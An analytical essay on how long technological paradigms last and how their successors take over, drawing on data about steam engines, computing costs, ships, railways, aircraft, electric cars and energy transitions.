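ln(F / (1 − F)) = 0.0192 × (t − 1988)

It gives 1.7% for 1776, when Watt's first engines reached about 1.8%. For 1960 it gives 37%, against about 41% at Eddystone.

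The line is much less useful for dating a particular advance. Smeaton's engine of 1772 only matched the line's efficiency for 1746, so it was 26 years late. The best Cornish engines reached 10% efficiency in the early 1840s, some thirty years early, and then stopped improving. Someone who trusted the line in 1842 would have correctly expected engines to keep improving over the next century, but should not have expected much improvement in the next few years.

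Extending the trend line to 2050 gives an efficiency of 77%. At 1,600 °C, with waste heat leaving at 30 °C, the Carnot limit is 84%, so engineers would have to achieve 91% of that limit, compared with about 76% in today's best plants. Unless they can build turbines that run much hotter, efficiency will probably fall below the line well before 2050.

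## Computing from mechanical calculators to chips

A clerk adding up a ledger and a laptop running a spreadsheet do some of the same work, so researchers can track the cost of a calculation across several paradigms. The fullest record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006.

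### Comparing a clerk with a laptop

Nordhaus sets the speed of hand calculation at one unit. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has about that much computing power. Most machines before the Second World War could only add, so he compares their addition times. For later machines he uses formulas that combine several features, such as one by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

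power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The top line measures how much information the machine handles in one operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the power, while doubling the memory adds only 1 to the top line. For recent computers Nordhaus switches to benchmarks, which time a computer on set programs such as chess and image recognition. He then links the measures into one series.

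A chain like this could drift over time, so he tested it. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. The 15% gap hardly matters at that scale, but the test covers only arithmetic. Benchmarks for ordinary software agree less well. Two of them showed improvements of 24% and 38% a year across the same 30 personal computers, released over eleven months.

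To calculate the cost of computing, Nordhaus assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus operating costs.

| Period | Cost of a trillion computations (2006 dollars) | Yearly fall since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $458 million | – |
| Late 19th century | $146 million | 3.8% |
| 1900–1939 | $92 million | 1.1% |
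| 1940–1949 | $26 million | 5.3% |
| 1950–1959 | $764,000 | 38.9% |
| 1960–1969 | $33,800 | 42.7% |
| 1970–1979 | $592 | 31.1% |
| 1980–1989 | $47 | 28.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 2 cents | 74.2% |
| 2000–2006 | 0.014 cents | 60.6% |

(The costs are medians. The published cost for the 1950s is a hundred times higher, but it must be a misprint, because only the lower figure fits the published rates.)

Official US government indexes show computer prices falling by around 20% a year between 1969 and 2004, much more slowly than the 51% a year Nordhaus estimates for the price of computing power. Part of the difference is that a computer now does much more than compute. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell.

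### The break around 1944

Nordhaus fitted a trend to the logarithm of computing cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and by 45% a year in the next decade. The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, but neighbouring years fit almost as well.

In a 1909 report, the Burroughs company found that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

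After the break, the cost of computing always fell fast, but not at a steady rate. The yearly fall slowed from 45% in 1945–55 to 22% in 1975–85, then rose to 74% in the following decade and eased to 61% after 1995. Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

### From gears to transistors

Decade medians mix old and new technologies. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists 187 devices individually and labels many of them by technology. Dividing the cost of hand calculation by the cost of calculation on the best machine of each type shows how much cheaper each paradigm made calculation.

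In 1820, Thomas de Colmar patented the first mechanical calculator to sell in quantity, though makers had built only about 500 by 1865. An 1874 calculator made sums 4.6 times cheaper than hand calculation, but a 1935 Marchant calculator made them only 1.8 times cheaper. The Marchant added no faster than a 1905 Burroughs machine, and the operator's wage, probably most of the cost, had risen.

Hollerith's 1890 census tabulators were electromechanical. Pins dropped through the holes in a punched card and closed circuits that advanced counters. These machines went from twice as cheap as hand calculation in 1890 to 18 times as cheap in 1907, a gain of 13% a year. Nothing on the list beat the 1907 machine until 1942. The data may account for some of this 35-year gap, since the list has few machines from the 1910s and 1920s and estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three.

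Relay computers, which appeared in 1939, used electromagnets to open and close switches. Many could follow a sequence of instructions without an operator, but they never held the record for lowest cost. The cheapest one on the list, the Zuse Z5 of 1952, was 23 times cheaper than hand calculation, while a tube machine that IBM introduced in 1948 was about 1,100 times cheaper than hand calculation.

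Vacuum tubes switch a current without moving parts, so they work far faster than relays. The first tube machine on the list, a 1942 prototype, was 51 times cheaper than hand calculation, and the best tube machine of 1961 was 42,000 times cheaper. That is a gain of 35% a year for 19 years. The 1961 machine also contained some transistors, but ending the period with IBM's 704 of 1956 gives almost the same rate (33%).

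Transistors switch a current inside a solid, so they are smaller and cooler than tubes. The first transistor machine on the list, built by a Japanese laboratory in 1956, was 16,000 times cheaper than hand calculation, which put it ahead of every tube machine. By 1966 an IBM computer was 1.5 million times cheaper, a gain of 46% a year. No machine beat it until 1974, when the Altair appeared, a hobbyist's kit built around a microprocessor. If the 1966 machine is left out, the gap between records runs from 1964 to 1973 instead. The gap covers the years when computer makers were moving from separate transistors to chips, and it overlaps with the slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain.

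### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. Engineers invented it in 1958, computer makers adopted it from about 1965, and in 1971 Intel put a whole processor on one chip. The cost of computing on chips fell by 45% a year from the Altair to a 2002 Dell, the last computer in Nordhaus's list. By then a calculation was 600 billion times cheaper than one done by hand.

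In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every 18 months, according to Nordhaus, or every two years, according to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Transistor counts fit two years better. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first processor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, a growth rate of 34% a year.

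Moore's law is about the number of transistors and does not by itself make a chip faster. The extra speed came from a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A chip's power consumption is roughly

P = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors, C the electrical charge each one stores per volt, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4 and V² by 2. Electrons have less distance to cover, so f can rise by 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power, and since twice as many fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. It does 2.8 times as much work for the same heat. With a new generation every two years, that is 52% a year.

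The inventor Ray Kurzweil said in Edge's *The Singularity* that transistors double in both number and speed every two years, which would quadruple computing power. Clock speeds rose more slowly than that, by 28% to 30% a year between the 1980s and the early 2000s. Shrinking transistors alone would have raised them by only 17% a year, but designers also divided instructions into shorter steps.

Dennard's rule stopped working around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor needs a minimum voltage, called the threshold voltage, to switch on. Lowering it lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. At room temperature, even in an ideal transistor, the leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts or so cut from the threshold voltage. With the voltage fixed, doubling the number of transistors raises a chip's heat by 40% if the clock speed stays the same,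 and doubles it if the clock speed rises by the usual factor of 1.4. The fastest Intel desktop processors ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 6.2 GHz in 2024, a gain of 2.4% a year. By the 3% threshold used for lamps and engines, the chip's fast gains in clock speed ended in 2004.

### Many cores and graphics processors

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Personal computers with two cores went on sale in 2005. But a program benefits only if it can divide its work. If a share p of the work can run on n cores at once, the program speeds up by a factor of

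1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

If 95% of a program can run in parallel, sixteen cores make it 9.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) go further in the same direction, devoting most of their transistors to thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different data. Nvidia designed its GPUs to draw images for games, and in 2007 it released software that made them much easier to use for other work. GPUs suit tasks in which p is close to 1, such as the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in a neural network.

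If a paradigm is defined by one working principle, both changes are repairs to the old paradigm, because the calculation still takes place in silicon transistors on a chip. The argument for calling the GPU a new paradigm is that its design required programmers to write software differently, and the price of computing fell much faster for some tasks than for others. A researcher who marks paradigms by dominant designs could reasonably start a new one in 2007, but should then also split the steam piston paradigm at Watt's condenser.

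In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth paradigm, with carbon nanotubes as his favourite candidate. Chipmakers were still shrinking transistors in 2025. They have also adopted raised transistors and stacked memory, but these are made of silicon, so three-dimensional designs have so far prolonged the use of silicon chips.

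Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that AI hardware costs fall by 30% a year. This is equivalent to a continuous improvement rate of 36% a year, which doubles performance per dollar every 1.9 years. That rate is well below the 61% that Nordhaus found for 1995–2006 and about the same as his figure for 1965–75. The comparison is rough because AI chips do a narrower job than the computers in his sample.

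Price-performance also grows more slowly than the power of the largest machines, whose owners can spend more. The speed of the world's top supercomputer grew at a continuously compounded rate of 63% a year between 1993 and 2006. The 2006 leader, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors. A standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell. The computing power used to train AI systems has also grown through both higher spending and better chips.

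### Five paradigms, two eras or one curve

| Paradigm | First used | Times cheaper than hand calculation | Run of fast gains (3% a year or more) | Crossover with successor | Gap to next introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1820 | 4.6 (1874), 1.8 (1935) | None | 1902, electromechanical | 70 years |
| Electromechanical | 1890 | 2 (1890), 18 (1907) | 1890–1907, 17 years (13%) | 1942, tube | 49 years |
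| Relay | 1939 | 0.9 (1939), 23 (1952) | 1939–1952, 13 years (25%) | 1942, tube | 3 years |
| Vacuum tube | 1942 | 51 (1942), 42,000 (1961) | 1942–1961, 19 years (35%) | 1956, transistor | 14 years |
| Separate transistors | 1956 | 16,000 (1956), 1.5 million (1966) | 1956–1966, 10 years (46%) | 1974, chip | 9 years |
| Chip | About 1965 | 2 million (1974), 600 billion (2002) | 1974 to now, 52+ years (45% until 2002, recently about 36%) | None yet | 61+ years |

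Some of these dates are for research machines. If only products count, tubes start in 1948 with IBM's machine. The dates also depend on the sample. Nordhaus dates each technology by the machines in his data, so microprocessors begin in 1981 in his 2002 version but in 1971 in his 2007 version. That change alone shortens the gap after the transistor from 25 years to 15.

Kurzweil counts five paradigms, leaving out purely mechanical calculators and ending with the chip. His dates can't be used to calculate lifetimes, because he dates tubes by a 1952 computer but transistors by their invention around 1947, which puts transistors before the tubes they replaced. He also holds that each paradigm "runs out of steam" before the next one takes over. That fits the electromechanical machines, if the long wait after 1907 is real, but not tubes, which were still improving by about a third a year when transistors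 overtook them. Relays never led on cost. If we count only the paradigms that led, and combine separate transistors with chips because they share a working principle, there are three.

| Reading | Starting dates | Lengths in years, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's five paradigms, redated | 1890, 1939, 1942, 1956, 1965 | 49, 3, 14, 9, 61+ |
| Working principles that led on cost | 1890, 1942, 1956 | 52, 14, 70+ |
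| Nordhaus's two eras | 1850, 1944 | 94, 82+ |
| One accelerating curve | 1850 | 176+ |

The two eras describe the cost of computing well, but they reveal little about how one technology succeeds another, since tubes, transistors and chips all fall within the second. Treating the whole history as a single accelerating curve is the weakest interpretation. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In Nordhaus's data, however, the rate fell after 1955, rose after 1985 and fell again after 1995. The doubling time for AI hardware is now almost two years. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested Kurzweil's formula, a double exponential, and found that it fitted worse than a hyperbola on four of six measures, though by small margins. The test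 used data collected by 2006, so it could not reflect any later slowdown.

The chip has had the longest run of fast gains of any case so far, slightly longer than the LED's. That run is unfinished, so its duration is censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. The four completed gaps in Kurzweil's list have a median of 11.5 years, so a forecaster in 1965 might have expected a successor to the chip by about 1977. The average gap is 19 years without the chip and 27 years if the chip's gap is entered as exactly 61 years, but both averages are too low because the chip's gap is still growing.

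## Transport by water, land and air

Customers want different things from transport, whereas a sum is the same product whether a clerk or a chip works it out. A mine owner shipping coal wants a low cost per tonne-kilometre and can wait a week, while an airline passenger pays mainly for speed. According to *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998), a carrier earns about $20 for hauling a ton of soybean meal 1,500 km by rail, and about the same for sending a single express letter by air. If the letter weighs 50 grams, its sender pays 20,000 times as much per ton.

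Transport has no single agreed measure. Speed is suitable for passenger transport and cost per tonne-kilometre for freight. Network length measures how far a technology has spread rather than how well it works, but it is one of the few figures available for many countries over two centuries. For aircraft, researchers often multiply seats by speed to get passenger-kilometres per hour.

Speed seems to best explain why passengers adopt new forms of transport. Ausubel and colleagues cite surveys from about a dozen countries in which people travel for roughly an hour a day, whatever their income. With a faster vehicle, they go further instead of saving time. The distance travelled per American, including walking, has grown by 2.7% a year, doubling about every 26 years.

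### Sail, steam and motor ships

Robert Fulton began a regular steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807. *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (Grübler, 1990) measures the steamship's rise by its share of merchant tonnage. Worldwide, ships with engines took 55 years, from about 1866 to 1921, to grow from 10% to 90% of tonnage. National takeovers lasted from 42 years in Germany to 75 in the United States. Countries that started late caught up. American steamships passed 1% of tonnage in 1817 and German ones in 1852, but all six countries in Grübler's sample reached 90% between 1913 and 1929.

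Sailing ships lasted so long partly because their owners moved into cargoes for which speed hardly mattered, including the coal that steamships burned. Builders also improved sailing ships in response to steam, most famously with the fast clippers. These improvements had no visible effect on steam's takeover, which followed a smooth S-curve.

Steamship speeds rose slowly. The *Oregon* set an Atlantic record of 18.6 knots in 1884, according to AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in past technologies. The *Mauretania* reached 26 knots in 1909, an average gain of 1.3% a year.

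The motor ship burns oil inside its engine's cylinders and needs no boiler. The first, the Russian tanker *Vandal*, entered service in 1903, 96 years after Fulton's steamboat. According to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, the motor ship fleet grew from 235,000 gross tons in 1914 to 2,714,000 in 1925, or 22% a year, compounded continuously. In Britain, steam's share of shipping peaked in the 1920s, barely a decade after steam had finished replacing sail.

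### The spacing of canals, railways and roads

Grübler worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, with Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic. All three fitted S-curves to the history of transport. For networks, Grübler used

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.39 × (t − t0) / Δt))

where F is a network's length as a fraction of its eventual maximum, t0 is the year it reaches half that length and grows fastest, and Δt is the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90%. In the United States, t0 was 1835 for canals, 1891 for railways and 1946 for surfaced roads, so the networks came 56 and 55 years apart. Ausubel and colleagues likewise found that American network growth peaked every 50 to 60 years.

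Subtracting Grübler's dates for other countries gives a less regular picture:

| Country | Canals, fastest growth (Δt) | Railways, fastest growth (Δt) | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1835 (31 years) | 1891 (55 years) | 56 years |
| France | 1832 (41 years) | 1876 (47 years) | 44 years |
| Russia before 1917 | 1838 (114 years) | 1890 (37 years) | 52 years |
| Britain | 1784 (84 years) | 1858 (57 years) | 74 years |

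The British canal figures cover only England, and Grübler fitted a lopsided S-curve to the British railways. These four cases are also less independent than they look. Countries copied each other's railways, and the industrial countries all finished building theirs around 1930, even when they had started decades apart.

The spacing also depends on the measure. Grübler also calculated each American network's share of the total length of all transport networks, and by that measure railways peak around 1870 and roads about a century later. The railways' share fell after 1870 because roads were growing faster, although the tracks went on expanding until 1929. Miles of canal, motorway and air route carry very different amounts of traffic, so Grübler repeated the analysis for Canada using the value of the capital invested. Roads took about 80 years to replace railways there, as in the American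 length data. That supports his estimate of how slowly one network replaces another more than it supports the 55-year spacing, which he connects with long waves in the whole economy.

Ausubel and colleagues dated the steam locomotive to 1824, the petrol engine to 1886 and the jet to 1941, and concluded from this spacing that a new fast mode should enter about 2000. They expected it to be the maglev, a train that magnets lift off its track. Germany cancelled its planned Hamburg–Berlin maglev in 2000. Shanghai opened a 30-kilometre airport line a few years later, but as of 2026 no country has an intercity maglev network.

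The forecast rested on a selective list of dates. Airlines did not fly jets until 1952, and the list leaves out the piston-engined airliner, which began regular service in 1919. Dated by first commercial service, the railway arrived in 1825, the car in 1886, the airliner in 1919 and the jet in 1952, with gaps of 61, 33 and 33 years.

### From piston engines to jets

A piston engine pulls an aircraft along by turning a propeller, while a jet burns fuel in compressed air and pushes the hot gas out behind. Grübler fitted one S-curve to the power of civil piston engines and another to the thrust of jets. The piston curve reaches its midpoint in 1936 and the jet curve in 1966, and each takes 30 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

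The piston curve is convincing because engine power rose from 50 horsepower in 1909 to 3,400, about 90% of the fitted ceiling, before jets replaced piston engines on large airliners. The jet curve has since failed, because its ceiling was 29,000 kilograms of thrust and the engines that have powered the Boeing 777-300ER since 2004 produce about 52,000. A higher ceiling moves the jet curve's midpoint later, so 30 years is probably too short a gap between the two midpoints.

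Nakicenovic measured the performance of whole aircraft in passenger-kilometres per hour. The DC-3 of 1935 carried 21 passengers at 350 km/h, which gives about 7,400 passenger-kilometres per hour. The Boeing 747 of 1969 could carry 500 at about 1,000 km/h, which gives 500,000, an improvement of 12% a year for 34 years. Most of the improvement came from size, as capacity rose 24-fold and speed not quite threefold. Nakicenovic's curve has a ceiling of 1.2 million, which airliners have not approached. The Airbus A380 typically carried about 500 people at about the same speed as the 747, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021.

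### Airliner speed and Concorde

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, cruised at about 740 km/h in 1952. The Boeing 707 reached about 900 km/h in 1958. According to AirlineGeeks' *The Jetstream and Transatlantic Speed Records* (2023), airliners still normally fly at 800 to 900 km/h. At cruising height sound travels at just over 1,000 km/h, and drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches that speed. Flying faster would burn more fuel than most passengers would pay for.

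Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew at about twice the speed of sound, immediately surpassing ordinary jets in speed. But it had only about 100 seats, and Grübler estimates that it would have needed around 250 to match the 747's passenger-kilometres per hour. It also burned far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom largely confined it to routes over the sea. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The fastest trip an ordinary passenger could buy then became slower, which never happened in the lighting or computing records.

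Speed records did not reflect the stall in airliner speeds, because military and experimental aircraft were getting faster just as airliners stopped doing so. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows the record rising by 16 mph a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a new one, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. AI Impacts (2019) reports that land-speed records rose by 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first jet-propelled vehicles and by 164 mph a year afterwards, although jet cars are not sold for road use.

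AI Impacts took much of this data from Wikipedia without checking it. Its Atlantic series is probably reliable for steamships between 1841 and 1909, when shipping lines competed for a speed prize called the Blue Riband. It has far fewer records for aircraft, and none in the 15 years before Concorde. The largest jump, equal to 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate, is Columbus's second voyage, which AI Impacts attributes to luck and experience. The second largest, the first non-stop flight in 1919, did come from a new working principle. The series is therefore useful for dating new principles, but too uneven for calculating improvement rates over short periods.

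Wind adds another error, because crossing times measure speed over the ground. AVweb's *Near-Historic Jet Streams Lead To Record Groundspeeds For Airliners* describes a Boeing 787 that reached 838 mph (about 1,350 km/h) with a strong tailwind, though its speed through the air was normal.

Airliners' progress looks a little better measured by cost than by speed. Grübler reports that the cost of flying one passenger one mile fell from about 28 cents in the mid-1920s to under 5 cents in the 1980s, in 1967 dollars. That is an average fall of about 3% a year, but most of it came before speeds levelled off.

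### The return of the electric car

Electric cars went on sale around 1890, a few years after Karl Benz's petrol car, and made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. Their batteries stored little energy for their weight, so the cars could not go far between charges. Petrol cars became cheap after 1908 with Ford's Model T, and easier to start after 1912, when electric starters replaced the hand crank. By the 1930s electric cars had almost disappeared.

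Electric cars came back because batteries improved, mostly for other uses such as laptops and phones. Lithium-ion costs fell tenfold from 2010 through 2018, and by 2024 an average battery pack cost about $115 per kilowatt-hour. Tesla began selling its sports car in 2008, and Nissan introduced the mass-market Leaf in 2010.

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 25% of new cars worldwide in 2025, with more than 20 million sold, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). They were only about 5% of the cars on the road. In China they passed half of all sales for the first time. The IEA expects a 29% share worldwide in 2026, according to its *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). Sales of conventional cars peaked in 2017. The IEA projects that electric cars will reach about half of sales by 2035 under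 existing policies.

The gap between the petrol car and its successor is about 4 years if measured to the electric car's first appearance, or 124 if measured to its return with the Leaf in 2010. The 4-year figure fits the definition of an introduction gap, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to predict when petrol cars would lose their market. A list of possible successors should therefore include technologies that have already failed once, along with what held them back.

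### The transport record

| Paradigm | First used | Run of fast gains (3% a year or more) | Gap to next introduction | Crossover with successor | Successor's takeover (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship | Antiquity | None known | No meaningful start date | About 1840, steam (Atlantic speed) | 1866–1921, 55 years (world tonnage) |
| Steamship | 1807 | None (1.3% a year, 1884–1909) | 96 years, motor ship | Not dated | From the 1920s |
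| Motor ship | 1903 | No performance series | 123+ years | None yet | None yet |
| Canal | 1761 | No performance series | 64 years, railway | 1840s (US network length) | About 45 years (share of US network length) |
| Railway | 1825 | No performance series | 61 years, petrol car | By the 1920s, roads (US network length) | About 80 years (share of US network length) |
| Petrol car | 1886 | No performance series | About 4 years, electric car (124 to its return) | Not dated | Unfinished, 25% of sales in 2025 |
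| Electric car | About 1890, again from 2010 | 2010–2018, 8 years (29%, battery cost) | 136+ years | None yet | None yet |
| Piston airliner | 1919 | 1919–1945, 26 years (3.8%, Atlantic speed) | 33 years, jet | 1952 (speed) | No estimate |
| Jet airliner | 1952 | 1952–1958, 6 years (about 3%, cruising speed) | 24 years to Concorde, 74+ to a lasting successor | 1976–2003, Concorde (speed only) | None |

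The canal date is that of the Bridgewater Canal, which set off England's canal boom. Many cells lack a rate because historians recorded the number of ships and miles of track more often than their performance.

Five successors in the table eventually gained a large share of their market, and the median gap before they arrived was 61 years, compared with 11.5 years for Kurzweil's computing paradigms. A gap of 11.5 years after the first jet service in 1952 would put the jet's successor in about 1964, and a gap of 61 years would put it in 2013. In 2026, airlines still cannot buy a faster airliner.

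## How long a successor takes to replace the incumbent

After a successor goes on sale, it can take decades to replace the incumbent. Replacement took 55 years for steamships and about 80 for American roads. In 2016 energy researchers began to argue about whether it normally takes this long. The two sides cited cases lasting from one year to more than a century, partly because they started counting at different events and stopped at different market shares.

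### The years before growth

A new technology usually spends years on the market before its share climbs. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) calls this the formative phase. During this time, firms test designs, find suppliers and first customers, and press governments for suitable rules.

Bento and Wilson compared several ways of dating the phase. It could begin with the first prototype, the first commercial use, or the first of a run of repeated sales. It could end when the number of manufacturers peaks, when costs fall fastest, when unit size or total installations reach a tenth of their eventual maximum, or when 2.5% of potential users have adopted. They chose repeated sales for the start and 2.5% adoption for the end, partly because they could find those dates for nearly all of their sixteen technologies.

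| Technology | Formative phase, preferred dates | Formative phase, widest dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engine | 85 years | 168 years |
| Steamship | 19 years | 114 years |
| Car | 23 years | 82 years |
| Wind power | 15 years | 115 years |
| Nuclear power | 13 years | 22 years |
| Jet aircraft | 7 years | 40 years |
| Mean of all sixteen | 22 years | 75 years |

The lower estimate for the car, 23 years, runs from Benz's sales in 1888 to 1911, when 2.5% of potential American buyers owned one. The upper estimate, 82 years, runs from a steam vehicle of 1873 to 1955, when the combined engine power of all cars built in America reached a tenth of its eventual level. Wind power also has a long upper estimate because inventors built the first turbine in 1887, ninety years before Danish firms began selling turbines in series.

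Technologies that could fit into existing systems had formative phases averaging 17 years, against 31 for those that needed new infrastructure or habits. The difference is plausible, but Bento and Wilson assigned the categories by judgement and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce it up to one time in five. They ran ten tests, so about two should have passed by chance. Five passed, but two of those results were the opposite of what they expected. Jets, nuclear power and a method of refining oil had short formative phases, which Bento and Wilson attribute to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price.

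All sixteen technologies eventually reached a mass market, so they can't be used to tell whether a new technology still struggling after 22 years is in a long formative phase or about to fail.

### Converting one definition into another

Takeover time (10% to 90% of the market) is easy to compare with other measures if the share follows a logistic curve, as Grübler assumed for most transport networks. The time from share a to share b is then

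time = (Δt / 4.39) × [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))]

where Δt is the takeover time.

| From | To | Multiple of the takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.09 |

The third row links the formative phase to the takeover. A technology with a formative phase of 22 years and a takeover time of 30 years needs another ten years between them to go from 2.5% to 10%, so it reaches 90% about 62 years after regular sales begin.

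A successor's share can be measured among this year's purchases or among everything in use. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, give the example of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Once regulations required them in the United States, all new cars had them in less than a year. The fleet of cars in use took ten years to complete 80% of the change and twenty years to complete 98%.

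Estimates of how long a transition takes can differ widely depending on what is counted, as they do for Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, calls this perhaps the fastest energy transition on record, with a rise from 1% to 25% of new car sales in one year. Grubler and his co-authors instead counted cars on the road and the fuel they burned.

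| Definition | Record | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new cars sold | 17% in 2004, 90% in 2009 | About 6 years |
| Share of registered cars | 40% in 2010 | About 11 years |
| Ethanol's share of road fuel | 18% in 2010 | Too early to estimate |

The 11-year estimate is based on new cars replacing 8% of the fleet each year, as the catalytic converter figures suggest. At that rate, flex-fuel cars would have passed 10% of the fleet around 2006 and 90% around 2017. Ethanol's share of fuel could stay low even after that, since drivers can fill these cars with petrol. The length of the transition also depends on the starting date. Sovacool notes that one could instead count from the first flex-fuel vehicle in 1980, the national ethanol programme of 1975, or a Brazilian ethanol engine of the 1920s. If a paradigm is defined as a working principle, Brazil had no succession, because a flex-fuel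 car has the same kind of piston engine as a petrol car.

### The dispute over energy transitions

The geographer Vaclav Smil has long argued that changes of energy source take decades or generations. Commercial oil production began in 1859, but oil did not supply a quarter of the world's energy until 1953. Coal took 103 years to reach 5% of American energy use and another 26 to reach 25%. According to Smil, a large country has too much money invested in mines, pipelines, power stations and engines to replace them quickly. Owners also tend to keep machines whose faults they know, even when better ones are available.

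Roger Fouquet found similar durations in Britain. Sovacool reports that in Fouquet's 2010 study of changes in fuels and energy services between 1500 and 1920, the average transition had an innovation phase of more than 100 years, followed by a diffusion phase of nearly 50. In *Historical energy transitions* (2016), Fouquet found that the fastest transition within a single sector took thirty years and that changes across all sectors took much longer. His innovation phases look far longer than Bento and Wilson's 22 years, but he seems to count from invention. Bento and Wilson's own figure rises to 75 years with their widest dates, which often start with a prototype.

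Sovacool challenged this consensus in *How long will it take*, a 2016 article, and set out the same evidence in the working paper. He lists ten quick transitions that together affected almost a billion people. In nine of them, a technology or fuel rose from 1% to 25% of its market in 1 to 16 years. In the tenth, Ontario cut coal's share of its electricity from 25% to zero in 11 years.

Converting both sides' figures to takeover times puts them on one scale:

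| Case | Reported rise | Implied takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, world | 10% to 25% in 30 years | 120 years |
| Natural gas | 1% to 20% in 70 years | 96 years |
| Coal, United States | 5% to 25% in 26 years | 62 years |
| Oil, United States, 1900–1925 | 2.4% to 24% in 25 years | 43 years |
| Air conditioning, United States | 1% to 25% in 16 years | 20 years |
| Nuclear electricity, France | 1% to 25% in 11 years | 14 years |
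| Natural gas, Netherlands | 1% to 25% in 10 years | 13 years |
| Improved cookstoves, China | 1% to 25% in 8 years | 10 years |
| Efficient lighting ballasts, Sweden | 1% to 25% in 7 years | 9 years |
| Gas stoves, Indonesia | 1% to 25% in 3 years | 4 years |

These takeover times are calculated as if each share were heading for 100%, which was often untrue. Gas's share of Dutch energy reached half in 1971 but was 45% in 2010.

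Grubler and colleagues objected first to Sovacool's 25% threshold, because historical studies usually measure up to 50%. They corrected for this by doubling his durations to 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for western European transitions in the twentieth century. Doubling is too much, because on the logistic curve they use, going from 1% to 50% takes only 31% longer than going from 1% to 25%. The corrected range for takeover times is about 4 to 20 years, so the choice of threshold explains very little of the difference between the fast and slow cases.

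Their other objections are stronger. Most of Sovacool's cases replaced one device with another that used the same wires, kitchens or roads. Denmark's quick change, for example, was largely a switch from oil to coal in power generation between 1976 and 1981, and Indonesia's government gave away the gas stoves. Many of the cases also come from countries that adopted a technology after others had spent decades developing it. Across 13 energy technologies, Grubler and his co-authors found that growth took longest in the countries that adopted first and was consistently quicker in later ones. Late adopters may also end up using less of a technology. Japan's car boom started in the 1950s and took a few decades, but by the 1990s Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the 1930s. A list of fast successes also doesn't show how often similar efforts fail. China and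 Indonesia changed their household fuels quickly, but India did not, despite many programmes.

Sovacool and Geels replied in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, asking analysts to state which part of an energy system they mean and at what scale, and to study what accelerates diffusion, such as rapid falls in cost. In a talk whose slides were published by NTNU, a Norwegian university, Sovacool also argued that nobody deliberately steered past energy transitions, whereas governments and many others are now trying to steer the move to low-carbon energy.

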